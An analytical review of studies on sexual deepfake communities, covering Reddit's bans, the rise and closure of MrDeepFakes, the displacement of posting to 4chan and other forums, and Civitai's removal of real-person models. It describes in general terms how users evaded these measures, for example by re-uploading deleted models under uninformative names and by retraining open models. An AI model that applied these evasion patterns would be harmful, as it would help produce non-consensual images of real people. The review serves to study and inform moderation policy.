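Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, reconstructed the history of r/deepfakes from an archive of Reddit posts that begins on 14 December 2017. By January 2018, members were writing about 7,600 posts and comments a month. Only 4% of the threads shared finished videos or asked members to repost old ones. Almost half dealt with technical problems, and 18% requested a deepfake of a particular person or discussed whom to depict. These shares are rough because many posts disappeared before they could be archived. About 95% of those who started threads wrote ten posts or fewer. In two months, only 14 posts sought a paid deepfake.

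Press coverage helped the forum grow. One former member later wrote that 100,000 people had "tuned in" because of the media. The coverage also contributed to the forum's closure. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind synthetic intimate images, Reddit banned the forum under public pressure.

In *Dealing with deepfakes*, Kikerpill, Siibak and Valli (2021) analysed 582 comments that users posted under Reddit's announcement of the new rules. Commenters found the change sudden and poorly reasoned, and complained that Reddit enforced its rules inconsistently. The researchers concluded that enforcement seemed to depend more on outside influences, such as media attention and money, than on a settled wish to reduce harm. The commenters chose to reply to the announcement, so they don't represent Reddit's users in general or the members of r/deepfakes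 in particular.

Kikerpill and colleagues used situational crime prevention, a framework from criminology that looks for ways to make an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding instead of trying to change the offender. Under this framework, closing the forum should have made sexual deepfakes harder to make and share. The size of this effect depended on how quickly the forum's members could find the same help and audience elsewhere.

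### The move to MrDeepFakes

Many members of r/deepfakes went to MrDeepFakes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, which also lists Discord, Telegram and the message boards 4chan, 8chan and Voat among the places where deepfake communities have gathered. No published study seems to have followed individual accounts from the forum to any of these sites. The evidence for the move is the timing, the similar range of topics and what members wrote about it, so nobody knows what share of the forum's roughly 90,000 subscribers moved, stopped or carried on in private.

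Some users left the deepfake community. In August 2018, after another deepfake site had closed, a MrDeepFakes member wrote that "the community lost a lot of its members" in the bans. Consistent with this, Timmerman and colleagues found that the MrDeepFakes forum averaged 725 posts a month between January 2020 and August 2021, about 9.5% of the number on r/deepfakes in January 2018.

The ban may not explain all of this large drop. January 2018 was the peak of a craze, and activity on r/deepfakes might have fallen anyway once the novelty wore off. The count also leaves out what former members did on Discord, Telegram or the message boards. It covers only forum posts, so it misses people who came to MrDeepFakes just to watch videos.

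The trade in custom videos grew while discussion shrank. MrDeepFakes contained about 450 paid request threads from its first three and a half years, or 11 a month on average, compared with seven paid requests a month on r/deepfakes. Timmerman and colleagues found a tenfold rise, but they compared the r/deepfakes average with the 70 paid requests on MrDeepFakes in August 2021, an unusually busy month. The forum still clearly had an established market, which r/deepfakes had lacked. Almost all the requests, paid and free, were for sexual material.

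Members who had lost several communities at once did not trust mainstream platforms to host another. One user predicted that a Discord group for deepfakes without sexual content would probably "get banned" anyway. Members advised one another on hiding their identities, and community leaders urged them to be cautious with journalists. Timmerman and colleagues advertised paid interviews on the forum, but of the more than 250 people who viewed the notice, one gave an interview.

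MrDeepFakes also drew in people who may have had no interest in pornography. Timmerman and colleagues sampled 30 deepfake tutorials on YouTube and found that 17 linked to free software whose pages sent users to MrDeepFakes for help. The researchers argue that Reddit made this worse by removing the technical discussion along with the sexual videos. Novices then learned to make deepfakes in a place where nearly every customer wanted a sexual one. The researchers warn that such blanket bans can increase the use they aim to suppress, and they recommend separate, well-moderated places for people who want to learn the technique for film or art.

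The argument is plausible, but Timmerman and colleagues' data don't establish it. Sexual deepfakes were the main attraction of r/deepfakes before the ban. A subreddit for non-sexual deepfakes existed when the researchers collected their data, so people with harmless aims could have gone there. Timmerman and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out why so many people preferred MrDeepFakes.

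### What a separate site offered

*Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of MrDeepFakes. In October and November 2023, the researchers collected the site's public forum posts, member profiles and each video's details, such as its title, uploader and view count. They did not download videos or contact members. The site had 42,986 videos, which named about 3,800 people and had more than 1.5 billion views. Of the people shown most often, 95% were women.

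MrDeepFakes attracted relatively little attention in its first few years, then grew quickly from 2021, when interest in sexual deepfakes rose across the web. By July 2024 it was among the 10,000 most popular websites in the world. Its forum did not grow in the same way. The difference between the two research teams' totals implies about 640 new posts a month after August 2021, slightly fewer than before, unless members deleted many old ones. Post counts, the only measure available for both r/deepfakes and MrDeepFakes, are therefore a poor guide to how many people were watching.

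Members of the banned subreddit had uploaded their videos to Reddit and Gfycat, as Gizmodo's *The Purge of AI-Assisted Fake Porn Has Begun* reported, and either company could delete the ones it hosted. MrDeepFakes hosted the videos itself, next to a forum with sections for guides, questions, collections of face pictures and requests. Its owners wrote the rules, so a policy change at a social media company could not close it.

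The site also let makers earn money. It verified 488 video makers, who received a badge, could sell downloads and advertise on the forum, and skipped the review required for other people's uploads. Viewers could pay them in tokens bought with cryptocurrency. Buyers had posted 830 paid requests by late 2023, and sellers or other members answered almost 95% of them, typically within 16 hours. Only 58 posts gave a price, ranging from $1 to $1,500, because most buyers and sellers agreed terms in private.

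Beginners also got help quickly. About 81% of question threads received a reply, half of them within three and a half hours. The tone was welcoming, and some members described the videos as art. In 7% of the paid requests that Han and colleagues read closely, the buyer presented the order as benefiting the whole community.

MrDeepFakes' rules allowed only videos of celebrities, defined as people with at least 100,000 followers on Instagram, YouTube, Twitter or Twitch, or 200,000 on TikTok. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often and found that 271 of them, or 14%, fell far short of those thresholds. They could find no online presence for 29. Two uploaders had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, who had small followings or none.

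Some of the 271 may have closed their accounts after the videos appeared, which would make the 14% too high. But the figure is more likely too low, because the researchers checked only the half of the site's targets who appeared most often, and the other half probably includes a larger share of obscure people.

The request section was no stricter. In the sample of 263 paid requests, eight buyers said their target was not a celebrity. One wanted a video of a girl he liked, and another wanted one of his partner. Verified makers answered both, and the second buyer later thanked his supplier for delivering within a week. Moderators had removed neither request. The site had an incentive to keep its makers and customers happy, and the people in the videos had no say in how it enforced its rules.

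### What the ban achieved

Researchers found that posting on the successor forum settled at about a tenth of r/deepfakes' peak, that paid requests became a regular trade, and that five years later the new site held tens of thousands of videos. These findings don't establish what the ban caused, because no study has estimated what would have happened if Reddit had left the subreddit open.

The safest claim is that Reddit stopped being the hub for deepfakes, since it no longer had a large, named forum for them. However, Han and colleagues cite a later study of Reddit discussions that still found subcommunities eager to help people make and share deepfakes.

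Casual exposure probably fell too, at least at first. Reddit shows popular posts from many forums on one front page, so a person who came for sport or politics could find a new forum by accident. Visitors to MrDeepFakes had to search for the site or follow a link to it. Nobody has measured the difference, and it must have shrunk as the site climbed into the top 10,000 websites.

The ban may also have slowed the spread of skills by scattering the people who answered beginners' questions. Any slowdown would have been temporary, because MrDeepFakes rebuilt the help section within a few years. In 2023, making a convincing video still took thousands of pictures of the target's face, a powerful computer and a lot of practice. These technical demands would have limited the number of makers whether or not Reddit had acted.

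The ban may also have made things worse in the long run by giving a determined group a reason to build a site that no company could moderate. But MrDeepFakes might have appeared anyway, since its income came from a market that Reddit was unlikely to host. The fast growth also began three years after the ban, when interest in deepfakes was rising everywhere. Neither the 1.5 billion views nor the 90% drop in posting can be attributed entirely to the ban.

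### Reddit bans that researchers could measure

Two other waves of Reddit bans produced better evidence, because most affected users stayed on the site and researchers could compare them with other users.

In 2015, Reddit closed a forum with over 150,000 subscribers that mocked fat people, and a smaller racist forum. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) matched each regular member with a similar user of related forums, based on account age, comment ratings and number of posts. They counted hate words typical of the two closed forums in everything both groups wrote on Reddit that year. After the bans, the gap in hate-word use between members and matched users shrank by 91% for the first forum and 81% for the second. In the first forum, 21% of members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matched users. In the second, 19% of members stopped,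 compared with 16% of their matched users.

The use of hate words did not rise significantly in the forums where members turned up next. But some members regrouped outside Reddit, and the researchers found 1,536 of the larger banned forum's usernames on Voat, where successor forums carried on. They concluded that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem" and had probably not made the internet less hateful.

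Reddit closed about 2,000 more forums in June 2020 under a new rule against hate. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) followed almost 17,000 regular members of 15 of the largest for seven months before and after. About 15.6% did not comment on Reddit again in the seven months after the ban, and they had been more abusive on average than those who stayed. Among the rest, toxicity (a software-generated score for how abusive a comment is) fell by 6.6% on average. For about 5% of the members, toxicity rose by more than 70% of the typical level before the ban.

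This study had no comparison group, which matters most for its figure on users who left. Much of the 15.6% could be ordinary turnover, since some users leave any site within seven months. In the 2015 study, between 10% and 16% of the matched users, whose forums Reddit had not closed, also went silent.

*Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026), a working paper from the University of Warwick, studied the same ban with a comparison group. It used about 2 billion comments from 2020 to compare people who had commented in 112 of the closed forums with everyone else. The two groups left Reddit at about the same rate. The most active members of the closed forums then commented more elsewhere, by 10% according to the paper's introduction and about 5% according to its detailed results. The affected users wrote about 20% fewer slurs per comment outside the closed forums. Most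 of this fall remained when the researchers compared people within the same discussion, so it happened mostly because users changed how they wrote, rather than because they moved to politer forums.

The Warwick result also casts doubt on the size of the drop in 2015. Di Lizia and Shevchenko point out that the earlier study counted posts in the banned forums, so closing those forums lowered their members' totals of hate words even if the members wrote exactly as before everywhere else. Their own 20% figure leaves out the closed forums and is a better estimate of how much people changed. However, a list of slurs misses coded insults, and the researchers did not observe other platforms.

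The closest parallels to r/deepfakes are two communities that left Reddit for websites of their own. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) studied supporters of Donald Trump and a forum of incels, men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. According to a summary by Cima and colleagues, activity fell significantly after the move, but some users became more toxic and more radical. The much lower rate of posting on MrDeepFakes fits the first finding. Nobody compared the earlier and later behaviour of the deepfake makers who moved, so it is unknown whether they became more extreme.

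### Why speech may be a poor guide to images

The improvement in speech depended on people staying on Reddit. Di Lizia and Shevchenko think that members had been carrying the language of the hateful forums into other discussions, and that this faded once the forums were gone and they spent their time among people who wrote differently. By contrast, a deepfake maker who moved to MrDeepFakes joined a community where almost everyone approved of the videos and many were willing to pay for them.

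Making a video also depends less on a website than writing a comment does. People write comments in reply to others on a site, so its norms and moderators affect what they write. In 2018 a video maker worked alone on a home computer and needed a website only to learn, find customers and publish. After one website closed, makers still had their software, pictures and finished videos.

Harm from sexual deepfakes also accumulates differently than harm from hate speech. Most comments stop being read within days, while a video can attract viewers for years. Videos on MrDeepFakes averaged about 35,000 views each. Moving hate speech from Reddit to a smaller site at least spares the Reddit users who would have read it, but moving a deepfake to a specialised site does not help the person shown in it, especially if a search for her name still leads to it.

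A few people can make most of the images. On MrDeepFakes, 657 of the 611,000 registered members uploaded more than 95% of the videos. Reddit's bans on hateful forums could succeed by changing the habits of thousands of ordinary commenters, but a ban on a deepfake forum could drive away 90% of its members and hardly affect the supply of new videos if the people who make them stayed.

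## Did the closure of MrDeepFakes in 2025 reduce the activity?

MrDeepFakes, where many members of r/deepfakes had moved after Reddit's ban, closed in May 2025. The closure took the largest public collection of sexual deepfakes offline but doesn't seem to have reduced the posting of new ones. On three other sites that researchers monitored, posting of deepfakes outpaced posting of other kinds of pornography. It is much less clear that the closure caused this.

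### Why the site closed

Congress passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. On 5 May, a notice on MrDeepFakes' homepage announced that the site would not return. NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quoted the notice as saying that "a critical service provider has terminated service permanently." The notice also said that lost data made it impossible to continue. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that the videos and forums were gone, and that 404 Media did not know which provider had withdrawn or why.

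The timing suggests the provider acted out of fear of the bill, but nobody has confirmed this. The president had not yet signed the bill, and its duty to remove images would not begin for another year. MrDeepFakes had already reacted to a proposed law in April 2024, when it began blocking visitors from the UK.

Bellingcat (2025), an investigative journalism group, offered a different explanation two days after the notice appeared. Working with Danish and Canadian news organisations, it had identified a Canadian man as a major figure behind the site. The site closed soon after reporters asked him for comment, and Bellingcat wrote that the closure "seems related to our investigation". This is also an inference from timing, and Bellingcat has an interest in the answer. Both explanations could be right, or the provider could have had an unrelated reason.

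If the notice was accurate, MrDeepFakes did not depend on social media companies but still needed at least one outside supplier. Other dedicated sites found suppliers. In September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had seized the domains of 12 sites that had used the faces and bodies of 1,200 people (*Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026).

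### Forecasting what would have happened

The best evidence on what happened on other sites comes from Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro. They counted weekly posts in the sexual deepfake sections of 4chan and two pornography forums they call Website A and Website B. Their data run from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025, which leaves 23 weeks after the House vote. Because the vote and the closure came a week apart, they treated the two as one event and did not try to separate their effects.

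They also counted newly active contributors on Websites A and B, people who had not posted in the previous two months. Some were probably returning members rather than newcomers. 4chan's users are anonymous, so there is no such count for that site.

To measure the effect, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining similar cases the event did not affect. Here the similar cases were sections for other kinds of pornography on the same site. The method gives each section a weight, chosen so that their weighted average follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. The same weights then produce a forecast for the weeks afterwards, and the estimated effect is the gap between the real count and the forecast:

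gapₜ = Yₜ − (w₁X₁ₜ + w₂X₂ₜ + … + wₖXₖₜ)

Yₜ is the number of posts in the deepfake section in week t, and X₁ₜ to Xₖₜ are the same counts for the k comparison sections. The weights w₁ to wₖ are never negative and add up to 1.

Suppose the method gives a webcam section a weight of 0.75 and an amateur section a weight of 0.25. If the two sections receive 1,000 and 2,000 posts in a week, the forecast for the deepfake section is 1,250 posts. If that section actually receives 1,900, the gap is 650.

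No forecast is perfect, so some gap will appear even if the event had no effect. To judge how unusual a gap was, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if the event had affected it. For every section, they divided the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it. A high ratio means the forecast was much less accurate after the event than before it.

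They then ranked the ratios. The p-value is the deepfake section's rank divided by N, the number of sections ranked, including the deepfake section. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/N, when the deepfake section ranks first. If the event had no effect and all the sections were alike, each would have a one-in-N chance of ranking first. N differs between tests because the researchers left out sections with very little activity and sections that the method could not forecast well even before the event.

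### What happened on the three sites

| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | p-value | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
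| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, request board | Posts | +3,294.2 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The deepfake section ranked first in five of the seven tests. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro call all five results significant, although the p-value for 4chan misses the usual threshold of 0.05. No 4chan result could have reached that threshold, because the ranking included only ten boards. The five results come from only three sections, because two of the sections have separate results for the number of posts and the number of contributors.

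The increases were large on Website A and 4chan. Website A's deepfake section averaged about 1,440 posts a week over the whole year, and its increase was about half of that average. The increase was about a third of the average on 4chan's request board, which received about 9,500 posts a week, and about an eighth for Website B's "AI-generated" tag.

Website B's results are the hardest to interpret because users choose their own tags, with no guidance on what each covers. An "AI-generated" image may show a fictional person. The "Fakes" tag, which seems closer to what is meant by a sexual deepfake, followed its forecast. The fall in "Celebrities" could be chance or, as the researchers suggest, users may have started avoiding the tag. Posts can have more than one tag, so the three gaps can't be added together.

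On 4chan, the researchers counted every post on the request board, including replies. They also read the opening posts of 1,000 randomly chosen threads, without the images, and classed 86.1% as requests for sexual deepfakes. Most seemed to concern private individuals, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. The sample covers the whole study year, so it doesn't show whether such requests became more common after MrDeepFakes closed.

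### What else could explain the rise

On Website A, posting began to diverge from its forecast in mid-March 2025, and the difference was clear by mid-April, before the House vote or the closure. Users may have been anticipating the Act. They may also have been reacting to the UK's Online Safety Act, which had a compliance deadline for platforms on 16 March.

To check this, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis with the event date moved back to 16 March. The average gap rose from 737.1 to 762.7 posts a week and fell from 111.2 to 102.7 for contributors. Both measures still ranked first, and the ratio for posts rose from 79 to 635. The researchers conclude that the increase is real, although they can't tie its start to a single date.

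The check shows that the finding doesn't depend on the choice of 28 April, but it also weakens the case that the closure caused the increase. If the gap had opened only after the House vote, adding six earlier weeks with no gap should have lowered the average by about a fifth, to around 585 posts, but the average rose. This comparison is rough because the method recalculates the weights when the date changes, but the result is consistent with a rise that was well under way before MrDeepFakes closed.

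An incident took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, and it returned three days before the House vote on 28 April. Posting on its request board was below forecast before the outage, passed the forecast soon after the vote and kept rising through May. Half of the other 12 boards in the data are for cartoon and anime pornography. If people looking for fakes returned sooner than people looking for cartoons, a gap between the request board and the others would have opened even without a law or a closure. But boards were back near their earlier trend by about 19 May, so slow recovery alone would not easily explain a large average gap over 23 weeks.

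Better AI tools could have raised deepfake posting on all three sites. The synthetic control assumes that, without the closure, deepfake posting would have kept trending with the other genres. But better image generators make fakes easier to produce and do little for webcam recordings, so deepfake posting could have outgrown the other genres even if MrDeepFakes had stayed open. The ranking test can't rule this out, because better tools would also make the deepfake sections behave unusually. AI images of fictional people would be a more useful comparison, because their makers have the same tools and had less reason to care about the closure.

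The Act may also have affected some of the comparison sections, since it covers real intimate images as well as fakes. Website B's comparison sections include voyeur and "homemade" pictures, some of them probably posted without consent. If the Act discouraged such posts, the forecast for deepfakes would be too low and the gap too large. In May 2025, a large model host also removed models that depicted real people, and some of its users may then have gone to forums to ask for images they had previously made themselves.

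### Did the activity move or grow?

MrDeepFakes was probably too small to supply all of this new posting. Up to November 2023, its users uploaded an average of about 140 videos a week, and its forum had recently been adding about 150 posts a week. Website A's gap alone was 737 posts a week. If all of MrDeepFakes' posters had moved to Website A and kept up the same pace, more than half of the gap would remain. This comparison is rough because videos and posts are different units, MrDeepFakes may have been busier by 2025, and some former viewers may have started to post. Even so, growth from other sources seems likely to explain much of the rise.

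Most people in MrDeepFakes' videos were public figures, whereas most targets on 4chan's request board were private individuals. The board may have attracted some former MrDeepFakes customers, but its growth doesn't look like the same demand moving from one site to the other.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report growth as well as displacement. They write that all three sites recorded more posting and contributor activity in the study year than MrDeepFakes did in its seven-year lifetime. The counts for the three sites cover a single year, but the best-known count for MrDeepFakes, 42,986 videos, dates from November 2023 and so leaves out the site's last 18 months.

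Website A's deepfake section, with 75,297 posts in the study year, easily exceeds the MrDeepFakes video count. Website B's "AI-generated" tag exceeds it by only about 1,000, and would fall short if MrDeepFakes had kept adding videos at its average rate until it closed. 4chan's request board received 496,531 posts, but these include replies, and its contributors are anonymous, so they can't be compared with those of MrDeepFakes.

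These figures all measure posting, but the closure may have had more effect on viewing. Once MrDeepFakes closed, the people shown in its videos no longer had to request the removal of each copy on the site. Nobody has measured how much of its audience found the same videos elsewhere. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro argue that their counts understate the growth in engagement, because rising requests suggest a rising audience. But the audience could have shrunk even as posting grew, if casual viewers had relied on MrDeepFakes and didn't look for another site.

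### The forums that remained

In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) examined discussions on 4chan and Reddit from 9 June to 21 November 2025. Their data show what was available to people who could no longer use MrDeepFakes, but they begin a month after the closure, so they can't show its effect.

On 4chan, the researchers followed a recurring thread about making sexual deepfakes. The thread drew 282,154 comments, about 12,000 a week, on a board that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro left out of their synthetic-control study. Their study therefore missed a lot of activity on 4chan, one of the three sites it covered.

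Customers of MrDeepFakes would have found the 4chan thread a poor substitute. Users posted 17,702 requests for images, and the researchers found a reply containing an image or a resource for only 62 of them, or 0.4%. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers worked from text alone and their software often missed relevant posts. But only 41.6% of the requests got any reaction, whereas almost 95% of paid requests on MrDeepFakes had received an answer. A rise in requests on 4chan may therefore overstate the rise in images made.

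Beginners also got less help. On 4chan, 55% of requests for tools or instructions got a reaction, while about 81% of question threads on MrDeepFakes got replies. The help still seems to have mattered. Of the 172 members who used a persistent name and shared images, 71 had first appeared in another role, usually as ordinary participants in discussion. Before sharing anything, 40 of those 71 had exchanged messages with members who taught others. Medeiros and colleagues see this as a reason to act against the teachers. But their figures don't include the number of people who had the same contact and never made an image, so they can't establish that teaching made the difference. More than 95% of posts carried no persistent name, so this analysis leaves out most of the community.

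Reddit had a different role, as a place where someone who wanted a fake could still find a seller. Across six Reddit forums for AI-made sexual material, 3,683 posts and comments mentioned a commercial nudify service. Two thirds of these contained a referral link, which typically earned the person posting it free credits. Medeiros and colleagues found hardly any discussion of consent, and the word appeared in only one of the 3,683 posts and comments.

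The discussions also give some idea of how members regarded the law. In October 2025, one asked whether anyone had been arrested under the new US law, and another replied that nobody had and people were still posting celebrity deepfakes every day. But long-standing members described moving more extreme material to private groups on an encrypted messaging app because they believed the law did not reach it there. They wrote 8% of the posts in the thread and about a third of those that mentioned the app.

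Some evidence suggests that laws deter deepfake abuse. EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, reported on a search for legislators' names on websites that produce deepfakes. Women were far more likely to appear than men, and legislators were less likely to appear if their country had an explicit law against this kind of abuse. The laws may not be the cause, since countries that have them may also differ in language or in how well known their politicians are abroad. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data can't settle the question either, because they end in September 2025. By then, the Take It Down Act's criminal penalties had been in force for only a few months, and platforms did not yet have to remove anything under the act.

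### Two sex-advertising sites in 2018

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare their findings with an earlier pair of closures. In 2018, the US Congress passed two bills against online sex trafficking, FOSTA and SESTA, and two large sex-advertising sites stopped operating two weeks later. In a 2022 paper, Zeng, Danaher and Smith found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, the number of adverts and visitors had risen significantly on offshore sites beyond the reach of US law.

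The sequence and direction of movement in 2025 were similar. Website A seems to ignore removal requests and has no formal channel for them, and its domain and hosting records point to Belize. Website B names a contact person and keeps a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers that have asked it not to host their material. Website A had a much larger increase relative to its size than Website B. However, two sites are too few to establish a pattern, and Website A's increase started before the closure.

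The comparison also has limits. People who sell sex through adverts need customers, so they have a strong reason to replace a lost site quickly. Many deepfakes are free, and much of the activity on 4chan continues without payment. The 2025 data show no sign that people with no income at stake gave up more easily, though one might expect them to.

Moving offshore also has different consequences for deepfakes than for adverts, because a deepfake shows a person who never agreed to it, while an advert is usually for a service someone is offering. If a deepfake moves from a site that responds to complaints to one that ignores them, the person shown loses a way to get it taken down, even if fewer people see it there.

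## Do bans hold when they govern the tools that make the images?

A social network that bans sexual deepfakes can only decide whether to carry images that someone has already made, usually with another company's software. The company that runs the software can step in sooner by refusing the request, checking the result before the user sees it, restricting who may use the tool, or withdrawing the tool. When a refusal works, the person targeted has no image to find or report.

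A company's control over its model depends on where the model runs. ChatGPT and Gemini run on their owners' servers, so every request passes through the company, and a new rule can apply to all users at once. Other developers publish open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer never sees what people ask those copies to do, and users can remove any filter that came with the model. If a website later deletes the file, new users can't get it there, but everyone who already has it can keep using and sharing it.

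Open image models are often poor at depicting a particular named person. Users get around this with adapters, small add-on files trained on pictures of one person, sometimes as few as 20. An adapter can then produce any number of images, so a model host that deletes an adapter may prevent far more abuse than a social network that deletes one picture, but only if it acts before people download the file.

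### Models of real people on Civitai

The best-known collection of these files was on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* found 34,439 models there that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times each on average. The tag also covered people less famous than film stars, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

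The finding that 96% of such models depict women comes from a smaller set of 2,083 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of every kind. The researchers labelled these by hand from their names and descriptions and never ran them, so they counted tools for making likenesses, not sexual deepfakes. About 14.5% of the celebrity models carried the tag "sexy", and well under 1% carried "nude" or "nsfw". But uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people.

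That rule governed the pictures on Civitai's pages but did not clearly forbid a model that could make such pictures elsewhere. An uploader could comply by illustrating a model of an actress with innocent portraits, whatever people did with the model after downloading it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) had described this gap two years earlier and warned that an abuser with enough photos could use the same tools against an ordinary person.

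Civitai did better where its rule covered the models themselves. It banned photorealistic depictions of children, and *Deepfakes on Demand* found no models designed to produce them. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for sexual images of children.

Civitai could have found most of its models of real people without examining faces, because its own records marked them. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, analysed the site's data on more than 221,000 adapters and found that about 15% replicated particular individuals. The company could have removed the marked models at any time, though it would still have missed models of private individuals whose names its staff and software did not recognise.

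### Paid requests

Civitai also let users offer payment for a model or image through a feature called Bounties. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. They used language models to identify requests for depictions of real people, then checked the results by hand and confirmed 323. Of these, 289 were for depictions of women and 31 of men. Actors and actresses were by far the largest group.

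Only 24 of the 323 requests were openly explicit, but that is a poor guide to how buyers used what they got. Most requests on the site were for adapters, which a buyer can combine with a model that makes nudes, and Ghosh and colleagues could not see the final use. They may also have missed some requests for real people among the explicit ones, because the language model refused to process very explicit images and had to work from titles and descriptions.

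Civitai put a notice on some of these requests to say that only non-sexual, non-commercial use was allowed and to tell the person depicted how to ask for removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the non-explicit requests for real people but on only 58.3% of the explicit ones, leaving ten explicit requests without it.

In August 2024, Civitai banned all requests for depictions of real people. Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests, including explicit ones, continued after the ban and were still on the site when they wrote their paper. They do not report how many requests Civitai refused, so the ban may have stopped some. But it did not end the trade, which took place on Civitai's own site and in its own currency.

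Four requesters said they wanted images of themselves or a spouse. One made that claim only after other users questioned the request. Civitai had no way for the person depicted to confirm the claim, so users had to judge consent themselves.

### The payment companies

Civitai adopted the stricter rule in May 2025, as it was losing its ability to take payments. It had already stopped users from earning money with content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. Its card processor then cut it off, and from 23 May users could not buy the site's currency or start new memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

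Civitai's *Policy Update* (22 May 2025) announced that the company would remove every model and image of a real person, sexual or not. The company said the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to be finished that week. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which had been signed a few days earlier. But as Medeiros and colleagues point out, the Take It Down Act does not cover people who supply the tools, so the payment companies' demand explains the timing better than the law does.

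Researchers and journalists had documented Civitai's models of real people since 2023, but the company stopped hosting them only when its revenue was threatened, and then it did so within days. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that a second model host restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities under the same kind of pressure, though the host called the change temporary.

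Civitai's quick ban on all likenesses of real people avoided the need to decide who had consented, but it also removed harmless fan art and models that people had made of themselves. Civitai acknowledged in its announcement that likeness models had value and said it was working with partners on ways to verify consent, so that some could return. Unlike courts or regulators, payment companies also don't have to publish their reasons or hear appeals from people whose work is removed.

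### Copies of the deleted models

Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, expected the ban to hamper the making of non-consensual AI pornography "at least temporarily". Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to data Wagner and Cetinic gave to 404 Media. By July 2025, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

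Users organised the re-uploading. They began planning an archive on Discord earlier in May, when Civitai first signalled that payment companies were forcing changes. Civitai then gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their own models before deleting them. That was fair to people with innocent projects, but it also gave everyone else time to make copies. The copies on Hugging Face had names that did not reveal whom they depicted, and the archivists kept an index on a separate site.

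The reporter counted only copies found on Hugging Face, so about one in ten is the minimum share of deleted models that survived. Those copies also far outnumber the models of real people that Hugging Face seems to have hosted before. *Deepfakes on Demand* counted 197 there at the end of 2024, although it covered only two families of models and left out those with few downloads.

Hugging Face's rules were somewhat unclear. The researchers read its policy as forbidding content published without the consent of the people represented, which would cover all these models. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly banned models of real people. When Transformer asked about the models for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and invited people to report it. But models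 are hard to report when their file names give no clue to their purpose.

Hugging Face would have done better to check its files against Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models than to wait for reports. 404 Media used the list to find the copies. It included a cryptographic hash of each file, which a host could compare with the hashes of its own files. As with StopNCII's video hashes, a match would almost never be wrong, but any change to a file would prevent a match. No one would have had to look at a picture or judge consent.

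Some users did find models harder to get. In July 2025, one member of the 4chan thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied complained of being unable to find adapters for two women, and said people now had to make celebrity adapters privately. Mentions of models, adapters and similar resources in that thread rose briefly in July and August, and Medeiros and colleagues suggest that activity may have moved there from Civitai. But their data begin after the ban, so they cannot compare the rise with earlier activity, and it began more than a month after the deletions.

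### What people use on 4chan

Nobody has measured whether Civitai's ban reduced the number of sexual deepfakes. The closest evidence on how people make them now is in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026). The researchers collected 3,661 threads from 4chan's request board between 27 January and 8 March 2026 and used several automated classifiers to identify 24,105 sexual deepfakes, including 8,203 videos.

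They then ran a commercial detector that guesses which model made an image. It attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to Stable Diffusion, a family of open models first released in 2022, and another 15.3% to a second open family. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to one open video model. These shares are estimates and exclude photos that users had only partly altered, because the detector often misclassifies those as real.

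The developers of the leading video model reported that they had filtered inappropriate material out of its training data, but users could still retrain the published model to make sexual videos. The main limit on rules for open models is that developers can't enforce conditions on people who already have the file, though they can choose what to release.

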